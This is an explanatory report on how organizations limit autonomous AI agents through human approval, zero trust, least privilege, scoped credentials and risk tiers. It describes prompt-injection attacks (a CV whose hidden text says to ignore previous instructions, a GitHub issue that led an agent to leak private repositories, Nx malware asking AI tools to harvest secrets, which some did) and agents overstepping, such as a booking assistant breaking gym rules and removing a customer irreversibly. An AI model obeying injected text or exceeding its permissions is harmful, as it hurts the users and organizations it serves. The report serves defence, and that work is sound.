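# Human approval of actions by autonomous AI agents

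## Why an agent's actions need separate permission

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. Organizations use agents to handle supplier payments, sort support tickets, change database records and install software updates. One way they limit what agents do is to require human approval, which means the software holds a proposed action until an authorized person accepts or rejects it. The practice draws on the computer security ideas of zero trust and least privilege, and on 1970s research into how people and machines can share control of a task.

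### How an agent acts

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and generates more text. The model cannot move money or delete a file on its own. In 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance describes the model as one part of a larger system that also contains tools, outside data sources, a memory and planning workflows.

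An agent works in a loop. The model reads the designers' instructions, the user's request and any text that has come in since. It then proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as a payment function with a payee, an account number and an amount filled in. Ordinary software executes the call using the credentials the organization has given the agent. The software adds the result (such as a bank's confirmation, an error message or the body of an email) to the text the model reads, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

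Proposing an action and executing it are separate steps, so a check can be placed between them. One weakness of the loop is that tool results are added to the same text as the user's instructions, so an agent that looks up a supplier's bank details on a web page also reads everything else on the page.

### What a valid login leaves open

Computer systems usually check whether a request comes from an account with permission to make it. An agent passes this check easily because it has an account with the necessary permissions. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns organizations against assuming that once someone has logged in, all their later requests are equally valid. That assumption is even weaker for agents, because an agent can use a genuine account to take an action that nobody wanted.

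Sometimes the agent misreads its task. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots. Engineers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. In a real case reported by ABC News in Australia in August 2026, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the user had not explicitly approved this method, and the agent could not undo what it had done. The booking system presumably should have blocked the changes, but the user might well have objected too, if given the chance.

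An agent can also follow instructions from the wrong person. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system can add hidden text to their CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

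The article's title refers to an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form. Designers can reliably prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data apart. An LLM can't separate them, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and no part of that text has a protected status as instruction. Training and filtering make an attack harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Tools make these attacks more serious. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), manipulating a prompt used to produce incorrect text and now produces incorrect actions.

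### The confused deputy

Long before LLMs, security engineers called this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a privileged program that acts for someone with fewer rights. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system's check correctly showed that the compiler was allowed to write there, so the compiler overwrote the file and the billing information was lost.

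Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own license and the rights of whoever ran it. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy favoured fixing this with capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Users can then give the compiler only files they are already allowed to write to.

That remedy works for a compiler, whose inputs have fixed meanings. But David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable", since they may mistake the source of an instruction. The confusion can also spread between agents. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes how a compromised agent with few rights can send a forged message to an agent with many, which accepts it as legitimate and acts on it.

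*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an exact condition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a resource for a user, although

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

An employee who is not allowed to see the personnel database might ask an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent could answer because it does have access. Software can prevent this by checking the employee's rights instead of the agent's. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a harder case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Here, checking the user's rights does not help, because the user has every necessary right but a stranger's hidden text supplies the goal.

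The six agencies' main example is an agent that manages procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, the organization gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and evaluates those permissions once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to modify contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every entry shows a trusted agent taking actions it was permitted to take.

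This scenario is constructed, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen. It is useful because each step in it is ordinary. In the agencies' cruder companion example, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider is outside the IT group that holds such rights.

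### Authentication, authorization, approval and review

Organizations easily confuse four kinds of check on an agent's action: authentication, authorization, approval and review. The first two have had settled definitions since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting access to certain information. Approval is a person's decision on a particular action before it happens. Review means examining an action afterwards, usually from logs.

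The same 1975 glossary defines a forerunner of approval, the "prescript", as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access to an object. The rule exists so that a person can judge whether the access is needed.

In the procurement case, authentication would stop an outsider without credentials from posing as the agent. It would not stop an attacker who works through the agent, because the request really does come from the agent. Authorization could have prevented the contract changes if the organization had withheld the agent's right to modify contracts. Payments are harder to restrict, since an agent that pays suppliers must have the right to pay. Rules can cap the amount or limit the payees, but someone has to write each rule beforehand, and a fraudulent invoice that complies with all of them will still be paid.

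Human approval can catch cases that other safeguards miss. A purchasing manager asked to approve a payment may know that the supplier never changes banks, or that nobody ordered the goods. This only works if the manager sees the real payee and amount and thinks about them, and people who answer many such requests tend to approve them without thinking. Approval also doesn't help with an action that nobody thought to require it for.

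Reviewing an action afterward cannot prevent it. Review can help reverse the action where possible and prevent a repeat. In the gym case, the agent could not reverse what it had done. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an injection over several attempts, so a log of failed tool calls may expose them before they succeed. In the procurement scenario, a reviewer would have found the problem harder to detect because the logs contained only valid entries under a trusted name.

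### Zero trust and least privilege

Zero trust is a security design that checks every request instead of granting access because of network location or earlier logins. Rose and colleagues define it as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions, with the fewest privileges, on a network that the defenders treat as already compromised. They compare older networks to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint counts as safe. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the thing it protects. In the NIST model, a policy decision point decides whether a request may proceed, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. The US Defense Department worked on an early version called "black core", which moved attention from the network's perimeter to individual transactions. The Jericho Forum publicized the case against perimeters in 2004, and John Kindervag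 later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. The NIST document is not fully consistent, since its definition refers to decisions per request and its list of tenets refers to access per session. These are quite different standards for an agent that may make hundreds of tool calls in one session.

Least privilege is the rule that an identity holds only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. In Saltzer and Schroeder's original version, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a set of computer security course slides, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary for the job. They reasoned that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Two other principles on the same page apply to agents just as directly. "Complete mediation"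 requires a check on every access to every object and suspicion of any scheme that saves time by remembering earlier answers, which is how the procurement agent's permissions went stale. "Separation of privilege" is a preference for locks with two keys held by different people, like a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single deception is enough to open them. Human approval can serve as the second key, provided the agent has no way to supply that approval itself.

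Both ideas limit what a hijacked or mistaken agent can reach, but they provide no way to distinguish wanted payments from unwanted ones when the agent is allowed to make payments. Rose and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with human accounts, noting that an attacker with a valid human resources login may still get into the employee database. They also anticipated in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task on the attacker's behalf.

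### Approval and veto

Engineers have long studied how much say a person has over a machine. The best-known answer is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Later authors mostly cite the scale in a condensed form. The version here follows Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*.

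| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes all decisions and takes all actions |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then has to inform the person |
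| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides for itself whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the person |

Approval in this report means level 5, where the agent acts only if a person says yes. At level 6, it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. If the manager is asleep or the notification never arrives, a payment is held at level 5 but goes out at level 6. An attacker who can delay a message could therefore get a payment through at level 6 but not at level 5. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a general argument for the stricter arrangement. A mechanism that requires explicit permission tends to fail by refusing, which people notice quickly, whereas one that lists exceptions tends to fail by allowing, which may pass unnoticed. Level 5 does make the agent wait for an answer, so a veto may be better for an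 action that is urgent and easy to reverse.

The usual labels for the two arrangements, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", fit only roughly. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, for example, a system with a human in the loop does what a human tells it to, while a human on the loop oversees the system and may override it.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the scale's original table described a "single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched it to cover whole systems. The original scope is more useful for agents, since the same agent can be at level 10 for reading a calendar and at level 5 for paying an invoice. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher level always means more machine power. A computer that only presents options has considerable power if it can filter them and the person has no other way of knowing what they are. An agent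 at level 5 also has considerable power whenever it writes the description of the action that the person approves.

One solution would be to put every action at level 5. In *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) grant that an operator who monitors everything an agent does provides maximal safety, but they consider this very inefficient because the operator can do nothing else. That safety also depends on the operator's attention never slipping. They propose that the agent ask permission only for critical actions, meaning potentially harmful ones. The six agencies agree on reserving approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, but insist that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when it must ask. Their rule is safer because an agent that prompt injection has led to mistake a stranger's instructions for its user's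 can't be trusted to judge which of its actions are harmful. An organization that wants people to approve its agents' actions therefore needs to settle which actions should wait for a person and what makes that person's answer trustworthy.

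## What zero trust and least privilege require of an agent

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for each one that a person sees. Software allows or refuses the rest, and the better it does this, the fewer decisions people have to make. The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies lists what zero trust and least privilege require of that software. The requirements are easiest to understand in the order they apply to a single tool call.

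### One tool call, from identity to expiry

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to answer support tickets. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived, and the agent proposes a database call to look up the order.

The database must first verify which agent is making the request. The six agencies want every agent to have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The agent signs a message with its private key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. The organization keeps a registry of its agents, periodically compares it with the agents actually running, and refuses any agent or key not listed. Agent and service also authenticate each other through mutual TLS, a form of the encryption behind secure websites in which both ends present certificates. These measures limit impersonation. If several agents share one secret key, anyone who steals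 it can pose as any of them, and no one can tell from the logs which agent acted.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes a common pattern in which organizations skip this step and let the agent use a person's login. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account can do everything the employee can, and the records attribute its actions to the employee. That undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't later deny it. The post points to two existing remedies: SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to an account without handing over the password. Consumer agents are harder because a shop has no control over the agent a customer uses and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

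Once the agent has proved its identity, it receives a credential for this job, usually an access token (unrelated to the text tokens an LLM predicts). The agencies call for just-in-time credentials for privileged or high-impact actions, which the system issues only when they are needed. They also advise replacing permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job is complete. For the missing parcel, the token might let the agent read orders for fifteen minutes.

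This limits the harm from credential theft. A static key or an ordinary "bearer" token works for whoever holds it, from any machine, and such credentials are still common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% require credentials, 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Another survey it cites found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public pages of the code-hosting site GitHub, 2,117 of which were valid.

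A service can also tie a token to a key that only the agent holds. Under an OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent signs each request with that key, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

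The request then goes to the policy decision point. For agents, the six agencies adopt the stricter reading of the ambiguous passage in NIST's 2020 document. Under that reading, a central decision point verifies identity and authorization for each request instead of once per session, and the agent supplies a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Typically the service sends a random number and the agent signs it, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded signature.

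The agencies illustrate the danger of relying on old authorization decisions with a support agent much like the retailer's. The organization adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on cached authorization decisions, it can invoke account-management functions that should have required a new check each time, and from there the attacker reaches neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request could have blocked those calls, but not if the organization's policy was broad enough to allow them.

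A policy enforcement point carries out the decision. It belongs outside the agent, at the database or directly in front of it. Ganesan describes attacks on coding agents in 2025 and 2026 in which settings files inside a code repository bypassed the prompts meant to protect users. The safeguards ran inside the agent, so material that the agent read could disable them. The agencies prohibit agents from changing their own privileges for the same reason. If an agent could widen its own permissions, a stranger could instruct it to do so through hidden text. The agencies also prohibit agents from passing authority to other agents without approval, an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants.

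The system also logs the call. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed and approved it. Either rule would have thwarted the insider in their software-update example, who had an agent wipe the firewall logs. Ganesan proposes a stronger record, in which separate software that holds the agent's keys signs each entry and links it to the previous one with a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Altering or removing an entry breaks the chain, and an administrator can still stop the recording but can't hide the gap.

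When the agent closes the ticket, its credential expires and the system withdraws any elevated rights. This limits what the agencies call scope creep, in which an agent accumulates more access than its work requires. Unlike manual revocation, expiry also works when nobody has noticed that a credential was stolen.

### Roles, attributes and single actions

The decision point needs a rule to apply. Under role-based access control, the organization attaches permissions to roles and gives each account one or more roles. The retailer's agent might have the role "support", which allows it to read and update orders. Attribute-based access control also uses facts about the request, such as the time of day, the sensitivity of the data or a risk score. The retailer could let the support role read orders only during opening hours. Per-action authorization covers a single call with its actual parameters.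 For example, it could allow the agent to refund $40 on a particular order, once, within the next ten minutes.

Hardt (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* that only per-action authorization is precise enough for agents. Permission to use "the payments tool" covers almost any payment, while permission to move at most $3,000 to a particular payee, once, before Friday leaves little room for abuse. Many systems leave the parameters to input validation, which rejects malformed or suspicious values, but a transfer to a fraudster's account can be well formed. Hardt objects that validation only filters out bad input and never decides whether the agent may make the payment.

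Hardt has a stake in this as the designer of AAuth, a protocol for signing agents' requests. But NIST also describes the permissions in traditional access tokens as static and coarse, and mentions that an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can express much more detailed permissions. Hardt overstates the difference between attribute-based and per-action control, since an attribute-based system could treat the payee and the amount as attributes.

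Agentic Mesh's newsletter article *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* describes an "execution grant", a permission for a single action that names the user or process behind the task, the agent, the permitted action, the resource, any limits on the parameters and an expiry time. One grant might let a coding agent run the unit tests in one repository for the next five minutes. Another might let an agent read a service's incident logs from the past 24 hours, excluding customer data. An agent that delegates part of its job passes on a narrower grant instead of its full authority. Ganesan's stricter version of this rule requires the services, actions and lifetime in the second agent's permission to all be subsets of those in the first agent's, so a compromised agent can't gain rights by passing its work along a chain.

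### Least agency and the support agent's account

Least privilege restricts what an identity can reach. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has extended the principle to "least agency", which also restricts what each tool may do, how often and where. This helps because a tool can be far more powerful than the task requires. For example, permission to read an orders table lets a tool that accepts any database query copy every order when the task is to look up one.

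Suppose the retailer's agent works with a database of 2 million orders. To get the agent running quickly, the developers gave it an account that can read and write every table, and nobody has changed the password since. The agent writes its own queries, so one ticket with hidden instructions could lead it to copy or delete every order.

To cut this down, the developers review what the tickets require and find that the agent needs to look up orders, add notes to tickets and issue small refunds. They replace the free-form queries with three named operations, each running a fixed query with a few blanks for the agent to fill in.

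| | Broad account | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Any query on any table | Look up orders, add a ticket note, refund an order |
| Records | All 2 million orders | Orders of the customer who opened the ticket |
| Rows per lookup | No limit | 20 |
| Calls | No limit | 30 per ticket |
| Refunds | Any amount | One per ticket, up to $50 |
| Origin of requests | Any machine with the password | The retailer's support servers |
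| Duration | Until someone changes the password | 15 minutes |

None of the three operations deletes anything, so the agent can no longer wipe the orders, even if a ticket contains instructions to do so. Restricting the agent to one customer protects everybody else's data, provided that the ticketing system supplies the customer's number. If the agent supplied it, hidden instructions could lead it to enter another customer's number. Ganesan applies the same idea to logins, where trusted software specifies which service a signature is for and the model cannot change it.

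The numerical limits are weaker. Without the restriction to one customer, a hostile ticket could extract 20 × 30 = 600 rows, and an attacker who opened about 3,300 tickets could copy the whole table. Fraudsters with 200 orders between them could also claim a $50 refund on each and collect $10,000 without breaking any of the rules. A daily cap on refunds across all tickets would reduce the loss, but once fraudsters had used it up, honest customers would get no refunds that day.

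### Two credential failures

Two cases from 2025 show the harm that broad, long-lived credentials can cause. In May, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the first, an attack on agents that use GitHub through its official MCP server. An attacker posts an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, with instructions aimed at agents. When the repository owner's agent reads the issue, it follows the instructions and leaks data from the owner's private repositories. In Ganesan's account, the agent published the private contents in a public pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read.

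The agent used its own token, so the attack required no stolen credential, and the agent would have passed an identity check before every call. Ganesan traces the failure to the token's scope, which covered every repository the user could reach. If the token had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have read the private ones. Ganesan rates the attack as "contained" rather than blocked under narrower permissions, presumably because a stranger's text could still steer the agent within the repositories it was allowed to use.

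The Invariant researchers saw the problem as architectural, not a flaw in the server's code, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. Developers could avoid it by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many had chosen "always allow".

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that developers use to build software. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) reports that the malware searched developers' computers for keys and tokens and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets in code, found 2,349 credentials in 1,079 of these repositories and counted each repository as one machine. About half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian tested them. The day after the theft, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens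 to make 10,767 private repositories public. Those repositories contained another 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid.

The malware also told the victims' AI tools to search for secrets and write a list to a file. It tried this on 366 machines, but the tools wrote the file on only 95. GitGuardian thinks many of the tools refused, and some explicitly refused to run commands that looked like credential harvesting. Even if every missing file was due to a refusal, about a quarter of the tools complied, and malware can search a disk without their help.

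Short-lived credentials would have limited the damage most directly. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless the next day, when the attackers opened the private repositories. GitGuardian puts the time from theft to use at two to four hours, so attackers would have to act faster, and they probably could. Ganesan proposes keeping the keys in hardware, which would leave no credentials on disk to steal. He thinks this would have blocked the theft, but he has not yet fully built the system or tested it.

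The Nx theft also matters for human approval because an attacker with a stolen token can send requests straight to the service, bypassing the agent and any approval screen its software displays. Approval therefore protects an action only if the agent's credential can't be used elsewhere, or if the receiving service requires proof that a person approved the action.

### Impossible or merely tedious

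In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a security guide for organizations that use agents. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) summarizes the guide, including its three tiers of controls. Hardt singles out a test from the full guide, which is to ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Extra network hops, rate limits, unusual port numbers and SMS codes work by slowing an attacker down. They lose their value against an automated attacker that can keep trying indefinitely at almost no cost. The guide favors controls that remove a capability altogether, such as a network path that does not exist or a credential that nobody can copy.

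The retailer's table contains controls of both sorts. Restricting the agent to the customer who opened the ticket makes it impossible to reach other people's orders through the agent, as long as the ticketing system is sound. The 20-row limit only makes copying tedious, since a script can easily open 3,300 tickets.

Hardt applies the test to the guide's own baseline, a short-lived bearer token, and finds that it fails. A shorter life gives a thief less time to use the token but doesn't prevent its use. Hardt proposes that the agent sign every request with a key that can't leave its machine, so that there is nothing reusable to steal. That passes the test for theft but not for misuse, because malware on the same machine may be able to request signatures without copying the key. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature.

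Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a newsletter post, questions whether retries are so cheap, since AI companies charge for use and limit heavy users. These charges and limits may hold back attackers who pay their own bills, but others can use stolen accounts. OpenAI keys were among the most common credentials taken in the Nx theft.

The test also undervalues delay. According to David C, a prompt injection usually takes repeated attempts. A rate limit slows these down, which gives defenders more time to notice the failed ones. Organizations should keep such controls even though they fail the test, but they shouldn't rely on them alone to protect anything they can't accept losing.

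### Harm within the agent's permissions

The main objection to all of these controls, also raised in the procurement case, is that an agent can pass every check and still do harm. Anthropic accepts this about traditional access controls. Agentic Mesh bases its argument on this objection, saying that an organization can authenticate and isolate an agent without deciding whether a particular action belongs to the current task.

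Agentic Mesh proposes execution grants as the solution, and they reduce the problem. But something has to decide which grants to issue, and a written policy can do this only for situations its writers foresaw. In the retailer's case, software can check that the order exists, that it belongs to the customer and that the refund is under $50, but it may be unable to check whether the parcel arrived.

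Permissions are harder to set in advance for agents than for ordinary software, because agents choose their own steps. In the February 2026 NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. The organization has to grant enough permissions for the agent to finish its task, but an attacker who compromises the agent also gains any permissions it didn't need.

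An organization can avoid that choice by keeping the agent's standing permissions narrow and letting it ask a person to approve anything beyond them. SpruceID, a digital identity company, suggested in its response to NIST that an agent that needs more than its current grants allow should send a request to a human approver or another authorized agent. The request has to make sense on its own, since the approver may read it later and without having followed the task. The retailer's agent could then refund $50 by itself, while a $900 refund would wait for a supervisor, who could call the courier. The supervisor's approval would permit that one refund without changing the agent's other permissions.

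Human approval only works if the agent doesn't ask too often. NIST warns that too many requests condition people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving, and that such approvals no longer provide the accountability they were meant to. It compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. By Anthropic's test, an approval step that an attacker can trigger repeatedly is merely tedious. Narrow permissions also help, because software can refuse many requests before they reach a person.

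### NIST's agent identity project

The concept paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems to show how security standards work in practice. Booth and colleagues propose to build such systems for agents inside organizations, possibly for office work, security and software development. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The center plans to produce a practice guide, with examples built in its laboratories from commercial products.

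The paper was open for comment from February 5 to April 2, 2026, and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 conference session. The center has since published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, and it invites feedback on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) NIST's August blog post also drew on the comments, and a second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27. The session description still called the demonstration project "planned", so organizations choosing among the many standards have no finished NIST example to copy.

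In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human identity to support "human-in-the-loop" authorizations, and how to trace an agent's action back to a human authorization that nobody can later deny. When the retailer's supervisor approves the $900 refund, the agent still sends the request to the payment service. The service has to check which agent sent it, whom that agent acts for, and whether the supervisor approved this refund. Token exchange, an existing OAuth extension, can identify both the agent and the person it acts for. Ganesan proposes adding the approver's signature on the action.

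Any such link fails if the agent can pose as the approver. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to request the user's password and then impersonate the user. MCP's documentation advises against using the feature for sensitive information. If a supervisor types a password into such a request, the agent can approve its own refunds, and the log will record the supervisor as the approver.

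## How tiers of control are defined

A retailer's agent might issue a $50 refund by itself but need a supervisor's approval for a $900 one. Organizations usually set these limits using tiers. A tier can describe the risk of an action, the autonomy an organization gives an agent, or the maturity of the organization's security controls.

A high rank on one of these scales implies little about the other two. Suppose a bank's agent prepares $500,000 transfers, a person approves each one, and the bank keeps its signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware. The action is very risky, but the agent has little autonomy and the bank's controls are mature. Now suppose a small web shop's agent adds notes to support tickets without ever asking anyone first, and logs in with a password that nobody has changed in two years. This agent has a lot of autonomy, although its actions carry little risk and the shop's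 controls are poor.

The labels make the scales easy to confuse. For instance, Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) presents four levels of agent autonomy as a "maturity model". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is more precise and defines autonomy separately from permission. Three agents may all have permission to take part in supplier payments, but an agent at level A1 can only propose a payment, one at A2 can pay only after a person or an equivalent outside check has confirmed the payment, and one at A3 can make payments alone within set limits.

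### Sorting actions by risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Impact is the size of the harm if the action goes wrong, likelihood is the chance that it does, and reversibility is how much of the harm someone can undo. Deleting a table of orders has a large impact, but a good backup makes it mostly reversible. The agencies give resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples of actions that should wait for human approval.

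AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, uses similar criteria to define three tiers. Under its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, an agent takes "autonomous" actions by itself, takes "notify" actions while informing an operator, and takes "approve" actions only after a person agrees. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sets a stricter baseline.

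| Source | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, oversight page | Low-risk and reversible: the agent acts | Medium-risk: the agent acts and an operator knows | High-risk or irreversible: a person approves first |
| AWS, critical decisions page | Read-only: the agent acts | Low-risk changes: one reviewer approves first | Payments, deletions and outside messages: stricter approval |
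| Six agencies | No approval specified | Moderate stakes: several agents approve first | High stakes: several agents and a person approve first |

The two AWS pages differ on small changes. Under the oversight page, an agent can add a note to a support ticket on its own, while the other page requires a reviewer. A busy support desk could hardly follow the stricter rule without overwhelming its reviewers.

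AWS's notify tier and the agencies' middle tier also protect against different things. A notification gives a person the chance to reverse the action, which works for a wrongly changed delivery address but comes too late for a leaked file. Approval by other agents can prevent the leak, unless the same hidden text fools them too, but it doesn't require that a person be told. An organization that wants both protections can have other agents check the action first and notify a person afterwards.

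An action can be risky even if it is read-only or within a spending limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that reading sensitive data may change nothing in the system, but disclosure of the data cannot always be undone. Reading is therefore safe to leave in the lowest tier only if the agent cannot pass the data on. OpenAI also describes an invoice agent that notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may both be within the rules, but nobody gave the agent the job of renewing the subscription, and renewal commits the company to a contract.

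The likelihood of harm changes with the circumstances, so the same action may belong in different tiers at different times. AWS recommends combining fixed facts about an operation with signals about the particular request, such as its timing, source and any recent anomalies. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, starts with what untrusted content an agent reads. If a personal email agent also reads web search results, Clinton's default is to let it draft messages but never send them to outsiders without human review.

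The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they worry that an agent approved for such tasks could move on to riskier ones by itself. A high-stakes tier guards against this even when nobody intends the agent to do anything dangerous.

### Who assigns the tier

The agencies leave it to designers or operators to decide when an agent must ask for approval, since a hijacked agent can't be trusted to decide. AWS applies this reasoning to any LLM that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, including a separate one that only rates risk. For example, a support ticket could contain hidden text describing a $900 refund as a routine test. If that text led the rating model to classify the refund as low risk, the refund would go through without human review.

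AWS bases the final decision on deterministic rules, which always return the same answer for the same input. An LLM may contribute an assessment, but it is checked against these rules. Developers write the tiers in Cedar, a language for access policies, and a gateway between the agent and its tools enforces them before any tool runs. For example, a rule can send every refund above $50 to a supervisor, whatever the ticket contains.

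Where a rule is enforced matters as much as who writes it. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, distinguishes hard boundaries, which software enforces outside the agent, from soft ones, which depend on the agent's cooperation. It counts human approval as soft, but that is too broad, because a gateway can hold a deletion for approval whether or not the agent thinks it should ask. Approval is soft when the designers only instruct the agent to ask before deleting files. Resilient Cyber mentions an incident at PocketOS in which an agent completely ignored its instructions.

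Designers can still let the agent ask for approval more often than the rules require. The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. This is compatible with fixed rules as long as the agent can move an action into a stricter tier but never into a looser one. A hijacked agent could then use this power only to waste reviewers' time, which is harmful, but less so than a payment that no reviewer sees.

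Fixed rules may not cover every action, so the safer default is to block any unlisted action or send it to a person. OpenAI similarly recommends that when an update gives a read-only tool write access, the new function should stay disabled until its owner has reviewed it.

### Five roles for the user

Autonomy scales describe an agent's working relationship with people rather than a single action. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They treat it as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A simple agent that runs calculations all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every step.

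The five levels are named after the user's role. The examples for all five use the same agent and the same request, which is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
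| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks the user which literature to explore |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs a login, gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report, and the user can only read the logs or shut the agent down |

The approver is at level 4, the second-highest level, because the user sees only the actions that need approval and the agent decides everything else. The retailer's agent is at this level, since it handles small refunds alone and asks about large ones. In the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, however, an agent that needs approval is at the second-lowest level, because a person must approve every action it takes. An agent's autonomy therefore depends on whether any of its actions need approval and on how many do.

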